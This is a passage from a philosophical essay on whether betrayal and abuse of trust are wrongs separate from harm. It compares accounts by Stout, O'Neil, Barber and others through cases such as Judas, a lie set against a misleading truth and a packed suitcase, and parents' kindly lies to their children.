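Someone might accept that betrayal is a distinct wrong but disagree with O'Neil about what makes it one. In *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, Stout explains betrayal by the relationship between two people rather than by the opinion one has of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust says that trusting requires vulnerability to betrayal. Stout thinks this is only half right, because every betrayal breaches trust but most breaches of trust are not betrayals. For Stout, a breach is a betrayal when the relationship partly consists of a commitment to be loyal and the breach is a failure of that loyalty.

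Stout's example is a gang of bank robbers. The getaway driver lets the others down if she fails to bring a fast car, but she betrays them if she tells the police about the plan. On the way to the bank, the gang meets a passer-by who assures them he will say nothing. If he then goes to the police, Stout says, he has broken his word and ruined the robbery but has betrayed nobody, because he was never one of them.

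The driver and the passer-by come close to meeting the equal-harm test. The robbers trusted both to keep quiet, and they lose the same money and liberty whichever one talks. If Stout is right about the pair, neither the harm nor the broken word makes the driver's act a betrayal. Some will disagree with him about the passer-by. In a footnote to *Demoralising Trust*, Bennett describes a stranger who steals a laptop after promising to watch it, and thinks the owner would be right to feel betrayed. Stout would presumably say the stranger had only let the owner down, which sounds too mild.

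The case of Judas separates Stout from O'Neil most sharply. Judas was one of Jesus's apostles and identified him to the authorities with a kiss. According to the story, Jesus knew that he was going to be betrayed, and Stout assumes that he also knew by whom. If so, Jesus was betrayed without having dropped his guard, whereas the exhausted customer who bought the bond at eleven at night had almost no guard left and was not betrayed. This is a problem for the view that betrayal is just a name for harm done by getting past the victim's epistemic vigilance. A defender of the harm-only view could reply that trust gives access as well as lowering vigilance, and that Judas could do what he did because Jesus had kept him close. That is a reasonable account of Judas, but it doesn't explain the difference between the driver and the passer-by if both know enough to stop the robbery.

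To explain how Judas could breach a trust that Jesus didn't feel, Stout distinguishes an attitude of trust from trusting behaviour. A climber with nothing else to hold may grab the hand of a partner whose grip she doubts. Soldiers may surrender although they are fairly sure that the enemy will shoot. Each of them plays a part in a joint activity and relies on someone else to do the same. Jesus likewise relied on Judas's loyalty by keeping him as an apostle, whatever he privately expected.

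This works better for the climber than for Jesus. According to Stout, relying on someone means acting on the assumption that they will do their part. The climber can assume that her partner will hold on, because he might. It is harder to see how anyone can act on an assumption they know to be false. Stout suggests that a person might go ahead with a doomed project so that the other party will be responsible for its failure. But that person seems to give the other party a chance to do the right thing without relying on him to take it.

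O'Neil has a different difficulty. If Jesus did not expect Judas to be trustworthy, he did not honour Judas with a good opinion to live up to, so Judas did not betray his trust. O'Neil can reply that Judas betrayed his loyalty instead. O'Neil explicitly allows for several kinds of betrayal, and says that people can violate obligations of friendship that nobody trusts them to keep.

The reply is consistent, but it is harder to accept in more ordinary cases. In *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security*, Kirton imagines Yolanda, who strongly suspects that her partner Xavier is cheating on her and is still severely betrayed when she turns out to be right. O'Neil has to say that Xavier betrayed her loyalty but not her trust. If her complaint is as serious as an unsuspecting wife's, then most of what the unsuspecting wife complains of is probably also disloyalty, and her good opinion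 of her husband adds little to that complaint.

That would favour Stout, but his account doesn't show that betrayal is wrong. The getaway driver may have betrayed the gang and still done what she ought to do. Stout leaves open whether loyal relationships are good ones, and he cites Simon Keller's view that loyalty is not itself a virtue. He tells us which acts are betrayals, but the separate-wrong view also needs a duty that the betrayer breaks. O'Neil's account includes that duty from the start. If the driver had no genuine obligation to help conceal a robbery, then on O'Neil's account the gang's confidence in her did not oblige her to keep quiet, and she did not betray their trust by talking.

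Stout's idea of loyalty is also narrow. He adopts George Fletcher's view that loyalty always involves a third party, such as a rival lover or an enemy nation, whose side one declines to take. John Kleinig has objected that a loyal friend may simply get out of bed at two in the morning to collect someone whose car has broken down. Stout answers that this friend shows love, not loyalty, and that staying in bed would be no betrayal. But the friend who borrowed £500 with a false story did not side with a third party either. He wanted the money. We could say that he took his own side against hers, but so does anyone who breaks a promise because keeping it would be a nuisance. On a strict reading of Stout's account, he only let her down, but she will reasonably think that he did something worse.

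### Hurt without a complaint

The pain of being let down is a poor guide to which of these accounts is correct. Bennett describes Andrea and Ben, who have been close friends since childhood. When Andrea comes back from a year abroad, Ben has new friends and interests and no longer finds her jokes funny. He declines her invitations more and more often until the friendship ends. Andrea had trusted him to go on being her friend, and he has disappointed her. According to Bennett, this can hurt as much as a betrayal.

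Yet Ben may have done nothing wrong. Bennett grants that friends owe each other time and care for as long as they are friends, but denies that Ben owed Andrea his friendship. Pretending to be her friend out of duty would have been dishonest and patronising. We can suppose that he tried hard to revive the friendship and was as kind as possible when he failed. Knowing this won't make Andrea feel any better, and she can't console herself by blaming him.

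Bennett calls this an innocent disappointment of trust. A milder case is a housemate who has to leave for a family emergency on the weekend when he usually cleans the bathroom. Bennett resists saying that he had an obligation to clean it and a good excuse for not doing so, because that would make trust a kind of coercive power. People could put others under an obligation just by trusting them, and the others would then have to justify themselves.

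Kirton takes a grimmer example from Judith Herman's book on trauma. The crew of a sunken warship had been in the sea for about twelve hours when a destroyer arrived. It took the officers off the lifeboats first. The men clinging to a raft waited six or seven hours longer, and some drowned. One survivor, who later had psychotherapy with Abram Kardiner, became most upset when he described the rescue. Kirton thinks the survivor had no illusions about the navy's procedure but still felt betrayed, because it had shown him how little he mattered to his own side. Kirton concludes that people feel betrayed when someone threatens their need to matter to others, whether or not that person has broken a commitment. The example is less clear-cut than Andrea's, since one might think the procedure itself wronged the men on the raft.

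The earthquake survivors who felt betrayed by the ground show that the feeling can arise when nobody has done anything. Andrea's case goes further because Ben, unlike the ground, knew of her trust and disappointed it, yet she still has no moral complaint. Neither case refutes O'Neil, who holds that betrayal requires a genuine prior obligation. Ben had no obligation to stay friends, so he betrayed nothing. The adviser was obliged to give honest advice, so the case against him does not depend on how much the discovery hurt his client. But O'Neil's account covers only part of what people trust one another for. It leaves out what Andrea wanted most from Ben, which was for him to enjoy her company, because nobody can owe that to someone else.

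### Is trust really an honour?

O'Neil thinks that trusting someone compliments them. Simpson (2023) similarly argues in *The Value of Trust* that a person who trusts someone shows respect for them, whereas one who relies on threats or manipulation treats them as a tool. Distrust, by contrast, seems to be an insult. *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* (2020) distinguishes it from merely not relying on someone. Thinking that a colleague can't be relied on to be gregarious doesn't insult him, but distrusting him involves thinking badly of him.

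Someone who receives the compliment does not necessarily owe anything for it. A student who wins a scholarship and then does no work for three years has not lived up to the committee's opinion of him, but it is unclear whether he has wronged its members. O'Neil derives the duty from gratitude, which he understands broadly as the virtue of properly valuing benefits, but a person can lack a virtue without breaking a directed duty. To show that Sara wrongs Andy a second time, he has to rely on the claim that she insults him. That is plausible if she shrugs off his confidence in her, but less plausible if she oversleeps, is horrified, and rings him in tears.

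O'Neil says that the honour of being trusted cannot be declined, so trust that nobody asked for raises Bennett's worry about coercion in a new form. Hertzberg, in *On Being Trusted*, gives the extreme example of a note in which blackmailers say they trust their victim not to call the police. The note obviously doesn't bind the victim. O'Neil can explain why, since the victim had no obligation to keep quiet to which a second-order obligation could attach. He adds that even a sincere truster doesn't impose on anyone, because people can't trust at will in the relevant sense and the trusted person has to do only what she was already obliged to do.

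The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks. Suppose Sara has promised to feed the mice but would prefer Andy to have a backup plan. The evening before his flight he tells her, "I trust you completely." Although he could not choose whether to trust her, he chose to tell her, and on O'Neil's account the duty exists only once she knows. By speaking, he has given her more to answer for if she fails. His second reason still stands, since the remark adds nothing to what she has to do. Perhaps that is as much protection as she is entitled to. The trust also has to be real. Bennett describes a colleague who gets someone to cover for an inexcusable absence by saying that he could otherwise lose his job. He counts on her sympathy but does not trust her, so he has not given her the honour of his trust and cannot hold it over her.

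Naive trust creates a harder problem. Hertzberg argues that the weaker a person's outside reasons for trusting someone, the more strongly the trust obliges. His example comes from Luis Buñuel's film *Los olvidados* (1950), in which the head of a reform school sends Pedro, a boy from a street gang, on an errand with a fifty-peso note. Nothing prevents Pedro from running off with it. He takes the trust seriously, but a member of his old gang robs him outside the gates, and he is too ashamed to go back. If the head had merely calculated that boys like Pedro usually come back, Pedro would have had no extra reason not to disappoint him.

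On O'Neil's account, by contrast, the honour grows with the reliability the truster sees in the other person, and one would expect a considered judgement to be worth more than an indiscriminate one. Kirton discusses people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that makes it very hard for them to distrust anyone. They approach strangers with the affection that most people keep for close friends. Their good opinion singles nobody out, so it seems a small honour at best. Yet a man who swindles such a person does not seem to betray her any less than if she were a better judge of character. If anything, he seems worse. O'Neil could say that he seems worse because he exploits her condition, much as the caller exploited a tired customer, and that this is a different fault from betraying her trust. That may be right, but then we can learn little from the size of the honour about how badly he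 has treated her.

Hertzberg's view does not fully fit his own example either. He admits that the head of the school probably did not trust Pedro in the full sense, and was offering him therapeutic trust to give him some self-respect. Pedro took this for real trust and felt bound by it. On O'Neil's account, Pedro had received a favour rather than an honour, but he had no way to tell which. This suggests that people feel obliged by the trust they think they have received, whereas the duty O'Neil describes depends on what the truster really believes.

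Finally, some victims are too wary to trust anyone. Suppose Andy has been let down so often that he can't believe Sara's promise. He has nobody else to ask, so he leaves for the conference expecting to find the mice dead when he returns, and he does. Sara has broken her promise, but O'Neil must say that she hasn't betrayed his trust, because he had none. Pamela Hieronymi, whose argument Kirton reports, would find this natural. She thinks that a friend who reveals a secret betrays us more if we fully believed the friend trustworthy than if we had doubts. Kirton replies that she gives no reason to expect this. People who have been hurt repeatedly may come to feel less, but he thinks this is because they have become less attached to the other person, not because they trust less.

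Hieronymi and Kirton are partly talking about different things, since Kirton is mainly concerned with what makes people feel betrayed. O'Neil can accept that wary Andy feels just as bad as a trusting Andy would have, and that he has been wronged just as seriously overall. Andy has one complaint fewer, but the complaints he does have may be more serious, because it might be especially bad to break a promise to someone who finds it so hard to rely on people.

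Still, it would be strange if a victim's caution always worked in the wrongdoer's favour. A husband who has lied until his wife believes nothing he says can no longer betray her trust, so his own lies have deprived her of that complaint. She is still protected, as is a client who never trusted her adviser, because a husband's obligation to be faithful and an adviser's obligation to put his client first do not depend on being trusted.

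## Using trust to deceive: a lie, a misleading truth and a packed suitcase

A lie works only on a listener who is willing to believe the speaker. A husband whose wife believes nothing he says, for example, can no longer lie to her successfully. Other tricks work just as well on people who are unwilling to believe the deceiver. So we can compare deceptions that produce the same false belief and the same harm, but differ in whether they use the victim's trust.

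Ruth needs somebody to look after her dog this weekend, and her friend Tom would rather not. When she asks about his plans, he could lie and say he is going to Leeds on Friday. He could say, truthfully, "I've got a ticket to Leeds on Friday", without adding that his sister has cancelled the visit and he will be at home. Or he could leave a packed suitcase in the hall before Ruth comes round, and say nothing. In each case, she concludes that he will be away, pays a kennel £60 and never learns the truth.

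The suitcase comes from Kant's lectures on ethics. In the version in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* (Barber, 2019), Kant wants his neighbours to think he is leaving Königsberg, so he puts his luggage outside the front door and lets them draw the inference. Kant said this would not be a lie, and implied that it was less objectionable than lying. If he was right, harm can't explain the difference, because Ruth loses £60 whether she is lied to or misled.

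### What a liar asks for

In *Lying, Liars and Language* (1992), the philosopher David Simpson (not the Simpson who wrote *The Value of Trust*) says that a lie involves three levels of intended deception. Tom intends Ruth to be wrong about his weekend. He means to do this by misleading her about what he believes, and to do that by openly presenting himself as sincere, so that she sees he wants her to take his word. Simpson calls this last step an insincere invocation of trust. Tom may also mislead Ruth about his plans and beliefs by packing a suitcase, but in doing so he doesn't ask her to take his word for anything.

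An example with an eavesdropper shows why the third level matters. Alice and Bruce know that there are police on the road and that Clive can overhear their conversation. Alice tells Bruce that there are no police, so that Clive will believe it. She has deceived Clive about the road and about her own beliefs, but on Simpson's account she hasn't lied to him, because she never invited him to rely on her. Clive can resent being tricked, but he can't say that she gave him her word. Simpson thinks that lying arouses moral concern because the liar does more than treat the victim as an obstacle: "I appeal to you as a person, and then use that against you."

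Faulkner (2007), in *What Is Wrong with Lying?*, connects this appeal with manipulation. Telling people things can invite their trust, and trust can itself be a reason to believe. Ruth can weigh the sight of the suitcase like any other evidence, but if Tom tells her that he is going away, she believes him partly because she trusts him, and he has given her that reason knowing that it will mislead her.

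Not everyone thinks that trust explains why Ruth has a complaint that Clive lacks. Nickel (2012), in *Trust and Testimony*, criticises accounts on which the truster believes the other person will respond to her reliance. He argues that trust need not include this belief, and that any genuine differences between addressees and overhearers have a better explanation. His objection counts against one theory of trust, but not against Simpson's simpler observation that Alice addressed her false assurance to Bruce and not to Clive.

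### Abuse without betrayal, and betrayal without abuse

O'Neil wrote about lying in 2012, five years before the account of betrayal that he illustrated with Andy's mice. His main subject then was a related wrong, the abuse of trust. To abuse someone's trust is to use it as the means of deceiving or exploiting them. If Sara simply can't be bothered to feed the mice, she betrays Andy's trust, but she doesn't use it to get anything. O'Neil traced both wrongs to the gratitude that people owe for being trusted, and held that gratitude makes a different demand in each case. (For betrayal, the demand is to live up to the honour.)

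He also argued that methods of deceit can differ in whether they abuse trust, but not in whether they betray it. Tom's three options suggest why. Ruth trusts him not to deceive her, so he betrays that trust whichever he picks. But he uses her trust to deceive her only if he lies or makes the remark about the ticket. A neighbour who thought Tom was a habitual liar would ignore anything he said about Leeds but would still be fooled by the suitcase.

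A pair of cases based on Augustine makes the point more sharply, because both deceivers speak. In the version Simpson discusses, a man knows that there are bandits on a certain road and that his friend distrusts him. He truthfully says that there are bandits, hoping the friend will believe the opposite. Simpson calls him "a fiend, but not a liar". A second man also knows about the bandits, but his friend trusts him, and he says that the road is clear. Both friends set out and lose their purses to the bandits.

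These two cases nearly pass the equal-harm test, and it is hard to say that the fiend is any better than the liar. But their victims have different complaints. The trusting friend can say, "You told me it was safe." The distrustful friend was told the truth, and can complain only that the fiend relied on him not believing it. Trust can therefore change a victim's complaint without making the whole act worse.

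The liar asked his friend to believe him, and so encouraged the reliance he meant to exploit. The fiend only used the distrust he found, as the caller who rang an exhausted woman at eleven at night used her tiredness. The reply that trust and distrust are just two weaknesses, and that each deceiver used the one he found, therefore describes the fiend better than the liar.

But on this account, strangers can also abuse trust, as the man at the station did. The friend who told the same story had more trust to use, but he used it in the same way. Abuse of trust may therefore be a wrong in addition to the harm, but not one that only friends and advisers can commit.

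### Is the ticket better than the lie?

O'Neil concluded that deceit by communication in general is special, not just lying. Barber reaches a similar conclusion and offers a test for what counts as communication. He proposes that an act is expressive if it is of a kind that a person performs if and only if he acts with the intention that others recognise him as performing it. Promising, apologising and dropping a hint all meet this test. A person drops a hint only if he means someone to pick it up, but he can kick someone or cause a delay without any such intention.

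By this test, Tom's remark about the ticket is dishonest, like the lie, because he means Ruth to take it as telling her that he will be away. Leaving a suitcase in the hall is not expressive. But if Tom caught her eye, looked at the suitcase and raised his eyebrows, he would be communicating, and Barber would call that dishonest too.

Many people would still feel better about mentioning the ticket. *Artful paltering* (2016) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. It was common in negotiations, and many negotiators preferred it to lying. According to Time, more than half of the business executives in one study admitted using it in some or most of their negotiations. Participants who played the deceiver thought it more ethical than lying because what they said was true. But those who found out they had been deceived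 this way judged the deceiver as harshly as a liar.

Philosophers influenced by Kant have often sided with the deceivers. They might say that Ruth is partly responsible because she inferred for herself that Tom would be away. Berstler, in *What's the Good of Language?*, replies that Ruth's inference was correct, because Tom did mean that he would be away. Her mistake was to trust what he meant, and someone who believes a lie makes the same mistake. A victim's share of responsibility also doesn't always reduce the wrongdoer's. In Berstler's example, Pam knows that Gertrude is contrary, so she covers a dangerous building site with warning signs to lure her in. Gertrude ignores the signs and breaks her leg. Gertrude is partly responsible for her injury, but that doesn't make Pam's act any better.

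Courts sometimes put more of the burden on the listener. In *Bronston v United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a witness whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The witness replied that his company had one in Zurich for about six months, and left out that he had once had one himself. The ruling made it the lawyer's job to spot answers that are true but misleading. Barber finds this concession peculiar, since a court could require witnesses to be honest in what they convey as well as in what they literally say. Even if the ruling suits a courtroom, where lawyers have good reason to distrust an opposing witness, it would be a poor rule for Ruth, who has no reason to cross-examine her friend.

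By contrast, Rees (2014) argues in *Better lie!* that the listener's extra inference makes misleading generally worse than lying. A liar needs the listener only to understand and believe what he says, while someone who misleads also needs her to assume he is being cooperative and look for a further meaning. Ruth has to suppose that Tom mentioned his ticket because it answered her question. For Rees, this exploits a greater trust and abuses Ruth's willingness to do her part in the conversation.

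Berstler answers that the liar also depends on Ruth's cooperation, but at a different point. When Tom mentions the ticket, she works out what he means by assuming that he is being cooperative. When he says outright that he is going to Leeds, she makes the same assumption in deciding whether to believe him. This seems a good reply. It would also be odd to measure a deception by the number of steps the victim has to take. Berstler imagines a game in which a player can pass her partner a false message in plain writing or hide it in a word search. The partner has to work harder to find the hidden message, but the two are equally deceptive.

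Perhaps, then, the choice between the lie and the ticket doesn't matter. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that misleading is no better morally than lying when all else is equal, so outside some special contexts a person who feels the need to deceive might as well lie. As Barber reconstructs her argument, the distinction could matter only if the two differed in outcome, motive or method. The outcome and motive are the same, and the method seems to matter no more than whether an attacker uses a knife or a gun.

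Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, objects that the outcomes differ if the deceiver is caught. People who catch someone lying have reason to doubt both what he says and what he implies, but if they catch him misleading them, they need only doubt what he implies. His example is a television interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked the former Home Secretary Michael Howard the same question twelve times in two minutes. Howard never answered yes or no. Viewers could see that he was evasive, but Webber suggests that his refusal to lie may even have made his plain statements more credible. In the same way, if Ruth found out about the ticket, she could still get the truth from Tom by asking him a direct question.

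That is a sensible reason to condemn lying more strongly in general. But Ruth finds out nothing in this case, so Saul can accept Webber's point as a claim about outcomes and still deny that the ticket is any better than the lie.

### The suitcase again

The packed suitcase is different, because method does sometimes matter. In Barber's example, a man wants someone else's rarely used bicycle. It matters whether he asks for it or takes it in the night, even if the owner would never suspect a theft. A thief breaks a rule without which nobody could own anything. Barber thinks that people who communicate what they know to be false similarly break a rule that conversation depends on, while someone who merely plants evidence, such as a packed suitcase, does not.

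Kant claims that packing the suitcase is less bad than lying. Barber says only that the two wrongs are of different kinds, and thinks that planting evidence may sometimes be worse. A victim who discovers a lie can stop listening to the liar, but one who discovers planted evidence may not know what else around her is false. Barber compares the liar to someone who poisons a single well, and the planter of clues to someone who poisons the aquifer.

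Kant's readers may also prefer the suitcase for a bad reason, which is that Tom could claim he was only airing it. Barber uses two shoplifters to show why such excuses shouldn't count. One disables the security tags, while the other drops things carelessly into his bag and, if stopped, says he forgot to pay. The second is harder to convict but is just as much a thief. However, the availability of an excuse can't fully explain why the suitcase seems different. Tom could make an equally good excuse about the ticket ("I only said I had one"), yet the people in the paltering studies judged that kind of deceit as harshly as a lie.

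So the argument against the harm-only view doesn't depend on ranking the three deceptions. If the suitcase is less bad than the others at equal harm, then harm isn't all that matters. Even if it is just as bad, Ruth can say "I took your word for it" about the lie and the ticket but not about the suitcase, and the loss of her £60 doesn't explain that difference.

### Does every lie damage testimony?

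A defender of the harm-only view can reply that the extra wrong in lying is a real harm, but a small one to each of a great many people. When Tom deceives Ruth by communicating with her, perhaps he also damages the practice of testimony, on which everyone depends for most of what they know. MacIntyre (1994), in *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers*, quotes Samuel Johnson's view that truth matters to the comfort of life because people need "a full security by mutual faith". Deceiving her with a suitcase in a hall does not undermine that security.

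The idea that lying is wrong because it weakens testimony explains well why societies discourage lying, but it does much less to explain what is wrong with one lie that nobody discovers. Berstler points out that people lie to one another all the time, yet the practice of assertion seems unharmed. The damage Webber describes occurs only if somebody catches the liar. On this view, as Barber notes, a skilful liar whom nobody ever exposed would be less objectionable than a clumsy one.

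The defender can appeal to risk, as he did over the friend who read the traveller's letters, because Ruth might find out and become suspicious of other people. But the risk would be almost nothing if Ruth were about to emigrate, she and Tom were never going to speak again, and nobody else could check his story. It is hard to believe that her complaint would shrink as much. Risk also doesn't distinguish the lie from the suitcase, since Ruth might well become suspicious of other people if she discovered why the suitcase was there.

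He might say instead that testimony would collapse if everyone lied whenever it suited them. That is probably true, but it is a reason to think Tom has broken a rule he needs other people to keep, not a harm he has done. Berstler develops this into an argument from fairness. Words keep their meanings because speakers mostly assert only what they believe, and listeners mostly believe them. A liar benefits from this convention without doing his share to maintain it, like a man who dodges his fare on a train that would have run anyway. The argument also covers a single undiscovered lie, since the fare-dodger acts unfairly even if the railway never misses the money.

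But fairness does not show that manipulation by someone you trust is a separate wrong. On Berstler's account, a liar wrongs everyone who speaks the language, and Ruth has an extra claim against Tom only because she is one of them, not because she trusts him. The account also implies that Tom would be unfair to English speakers if he lied but merely deceitful if he mentioned the ticket, because no convention links having a ticket with going on the journey.

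We need a duty that Tom owes to Ruth to explain her own complaint. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whom Simpson quotes, held that anyone who asserts something to another person gives that person a right to expect that he believes it. They argued that lying violates this right and is "essentially a breach of faith". They applied this only to lying, but it seems to apply equally to Tom's remark about the ticket, because he offered it as an answer to Ruth's question. This right also explains why Tom would owe his apology to Ruth and not to English speakers in general.

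### Selective advice and guilt

Much manipulation involves no false statement. In one of Berstler's cases, a student asks his supervisor, Professor Smith, what he thinks of a paper. Smith hates the student, has spotted a devastating error, and hopes the student will embarrass himself by presenting the paper at the department's conference. "You raised such important questions," Smith replies, which is true. The student takes him to mean that the paper is good. An adviser does the same if his client asks which funds would suit her and he shows her only the three that pay him commission. Every figure may be accurate, but by offering those funds in answer to her question, he implies that they are the best he knows of. Both men abuse trust just as Tom does with the ticket.

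Other selective advice neither states nor implies anything false. Barber imagines a man convinced that all philosophers are obnoxious. An acquaintance who wants to keep him away from a party tells him, truthfully, that the host is a charming philosopher. She knows he will conclude that the host is obnoxious. Barber argues that she has not been dishonest, because she neither said nor hinted this. But she did use his trust to deceive him, since he had only her word that the host was a philosopher. Abuse of trust is therefore slightly broader than Barber's notion of dishonesty.

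The seriousness of the manipulation seems to depend on what the victim was trusting the other person to do. The man who dislikes philosophers was already prejudiced, and his acquaintance had never undertaken to correct that. But suppose an adviser has a client who panics at any mention of Greece, and he steers her away from a sound fund by remarking, correctly, that it holds some Greek bonds. She has a much stronger complaint than the man does, because she employs the adviser partly to tell her which of her fears are reasonable.

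Manipulation through guilt often doesn't depend on trust. Suppose Tom wants to borrow money, and reminds Ruth that he drove her to the hospital every day while her mother was dying. This is true, but he lets her feel that she owes him more than she does. If he puts on a wounded look for her to notice, he is asking her to believe in a hurt he doesn't feel. Simpson allows that people can lie with nods, winks and shrugs, so this may be an abuse of trust. But if Tom really is hurt and keeps bringing it up, he is using her guilt, which might work even if she no longer believed anything he said. Ruth may still feel betrayed if she had trusted him not to keep track of his favors, but he hasn't used that trust to get the money.

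Tom's act is harder to classify if he uses something Ruth told him in confidence. Suppose she once admitted, only to him, that she had gone home to sleep on the night her mother died. He brings it up now because he knows she will agree to almost anything to end the conversation. She gives him the money out of shame, not trust, but he knows her secret only because she trusted him. A stranger who had read her diary could use the same secret to get the same sum, and she could accuse the stranger of prying and cruelty. Tom did not pry, because she told him herself. Her complaint against him, besides the cruelty, is that he used what she had confided against her.

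## Manipulation for the target's own good: parents, teachers and friends

Ruth lost £60 and the adviser's client lost £10,000, but manipulation leaves some people better off. The philosopher Amy Kind sprays her five-year-old son's bedroom with air freshener every night and tells him it is Bad Dream Spray. His regular nightmares have stopped, as Millum reports in *Lying To Our Children* (2024).

The spray works only because the boy trusts his mother. In the adviser's case, trust raised the expected loss by making a harmful lie more likely to succeed, but here it makes a useful lie more likely to succeed. So if trust matters morally only because of the harm it leads to, a kindly deception should be no worse when the victim trusts the deceiver, and perhaps slightly better. Asking whether trust makes a kindly deception worse is a fairer test of the harm-only view than asking whether kindly manipulation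 is wrong at all, because the harm-only view is compatible with its being wrong.

The harm-only view seems to give the right answer in the case of the spray. Few people would say that Kind betrays her son, and he will probably laugh about it when he is older, though he might not laugh about some of the other lies that parents tell for their children's sake.

### What makes a breach of trust worse

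Parents often lie to their children. In a study by Gail Heyman and her colleagues that Millum cites, 127 American parents read about a mother who lied to her six-year-old to improve the child's behaviour or mood, and 78 per cent had said something similar to their own children. Some lies concern much more serious matters. In a study of thirty-nine Chinese parents with HIV, many had not told their children, and some had claimed to have tuberculosis, hepatitis or influenza instead. Some feared that the children would tell other people, and others wanted to spare them worry. Other parents tell an adopted daughter that she is their biological child because they fear she won't otherwise feel like their "real" daughter.

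Millum accepts O'Neil's view that people should live up to the honour of being trusted, and adds four factors that make a breach of trust worse:

- **The ill will it shows.** Lying to a colleague about when a meeting starts is worse if the liar wants to damage her standing with the boss than if he only wants cover for his own lateness.
- **How far the victim would have to reassess the relationship if she found out.** A woman who has been seeing a man for three months would have to rethink more if he had lied about being married than if he had added two inches to his height.
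- **The closeness of the relationship.** A best friend who cheats someone out of ten dollars does worse than a stranger who does the same.
- **The importance of the matter to the victim.** It is worse to lie to someone about whether her peers respect her work than about whether they like her shirts.

None of these factors is the amount of harm done. The second concerns what discovery would require rather than the harm that might follow it, so it applies even to a lie that nobody ever uncovers. Three of the four count heavily against hiding an adoption, even if the parents meant only to be kind. Hardly any relationship is closer, the subject is the daughter's own identity, and if she found out she would have to rethink what her parents had been to her. The spray involves an equally close relationship but scores low on the other factors.

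The list measures how grave a breach is, not how many wrongs it involves. Someone who thinks that trust makes a lie graver in itself could accept all four factors without accepting any further duty. Closeness also doesn't make a lie worse as consistently as Millum suggests. One of his examples is a parent who tells a child, for fun, that his bottom will fall off if he unscrews his belly button. Millum thinks this betrays the child's trust, and that any lie to one's own child is a worse betrayal than the same lie to an acquaintance. But most people would mind more if a stranger on a bus said it to the child. People expect more of those they are close to, but they also tolerate more from them.

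A defender of the harm-only view can also deny that hiding an adoption is harmless. An Australian study that included 823 adoptees found that wellbeing was higher among those who had known earlier and whose families discussed the adoption more openly. Someone who is wrong about her genetic father's identity may also not know that she has inherited a risk of heart disease or cancer. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) offers a more general reason to expect such harm. Manipulation replaces the choices of the person whose life is at stake, who probably knows most about it, with those of an outsider who probably knows less.

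Even loving parents can misjudge what a child needs. Ulrika Kreicbergs and her colleagues surveyed Swedish parents whose children had died of cancer. About a quarter of those who had not talked to the child about death regretted it, while none of those who had talked about it did. Trust can make such mistakes more harmful, because a child who trusts her parents may not ask the question that would make them reconsider. A defender of the harm-only view can therefore say that trust increases both the benefit of a well-judged deception and the harm of a misjudged one.

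To set this reply aside, suppose that parents lie to their adopted daughter about her origins and are right to think the lie is good for her. She never finds out, never needs her medical history and is happier than she would have been had she known. Suppose also that, when she was twenty, a clerk at the records office told her the same lie, just as kindly. She may have a complaint against all of them for hiding the truth. But it would be odd to say that the clerk betrayed her, and much less odd to say that her parents did.

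### What friends and teachers may do

Some kind lies do not seem to betray anyone. Suppose a man about to have a job interview asks his friend whether he looks nervous. The friend thinks the man does, but says that nobody could tell. Millum thinks this may not betray the man's trust, provided that he trusts his friend to tell him what he needs to hear then. It may even strengthen their relationship. In experiments, primary-school children, particularly the older ones, tended to regard characters who lied to help others as trustworthy, which fits Millum's suggestion.

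But the friend's kindness alone does not excuse him. Millum points out that someone who trusts a speaker to tell the truth because of the speaker's goodwill is still trusting him to tell the truth, not just to mean well. The friend is excused because the man wanted reassurance more than an accurate report. If the man had asked because he had time to walk round the block and calm himself, the same answer would have let him down.

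Greenspan gives a more general account of such permissions in *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003). She thinks that when manipulation is objectionable, it is because it sets unfair terms of social exchange, much as price-fixing does. The manipulator takes more than a fair share of power over someone else's choice. But the terms of some relationships allow manipulation. A teacher may interest beginners in her subject by hiding its problems and feigning uncritical enthusiasm. A friend may cheer up a depressed person by drawing her attention to what is going well in her life, and announcing the plan would spoil the effect. Students and friends give others some authority to influence them in these ways.

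People who give others power over them don't give unlimited authority. In Homer's story, Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he can listen to the sirens without steering towards them. Greenspan imagines a disloyal crew that takes the opportunity to mutiny. Ulysses gave the crew this power voluntarily, and it made the mutiny easier, but he gave it only so that he could hear the sirens safely.

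The same can happen without any harm. Suppose a teacher feigns enthusiasm for philosophy because her department will close unless more students enrol. One student signs up, loves the course and does well out of it. Greenspan would permit the teacher's behaviour if it were for the student's sake, but the student could reasonably object if he found out the real reason. He had let the teacher influence him for his own good, and she used that influence to help keep her department open. He would have less reason to object if a paid recruiter at a university fair had done the same, because he would have expected a sales pitch.

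This seems to support the separate-wrong view, because the student's complaint depends on his relationship with the teacher and not on any loss. But people also exercise their autonomy when they decide how far others may influence them, so someone who exceeds that permission can violate their autonomy as well as their trust. Greenspan says that the mutiny violates Ulysses' autonomy, and she treats autonomy and trust as two partial explanations that support each other. Her account therefore explains the student's complaint but doesn't show whether autonomy or trust accounts for it.

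### Would the trust survive the truth?

Annette Baier proposed a test for when trust is appropriate. As Greenspan describes it, trust passes if the truster would still trust the other person after learning that person's motives, and in particular which of her own psychological traits the arrangement relies on. The adviser's client would stop trusting him if she learned that he was counting on her dislike of reading prospectuses. The boy with the nightmares would probably still trust his mother if he learned that she was counting on his belief in magic sprays. The adopted daughter might stop trusting her parents, even if she understood that they lied out of love.

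The test has the advantage that it doesn't depend on anyone actually finding out, but Greenspan argues that it misses some objectionable manipulation. In her example, a woman with a reputation for high academic standards is asked to chair the committee that will decide whether another woman gets tenure. Her colleagues oppose the candidate but don't want to be seen criticising her, so they need someone else to do it publicly. The chair knows exactly what they are doing, agrees with them about the candidate, and values her own high standards, which the plan relies on, but she may still resent being their puppet.

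One could reply that the chair stops trusting her colleagues once she learns their motive for using her traits. She is happy with the traits themselves, but not with being made the public author of a decision that is really her colleagues'. The arrangement would then fail a test that covers their motives as well as her traits. This reply saves the test but makes it less useful, because we would have to know whether the chair's resentment was reasonable before we could say whether her trust ought to survive. The test was supposed to help us decide whether the resentment was reasonable.

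### A doctor who frames the odds

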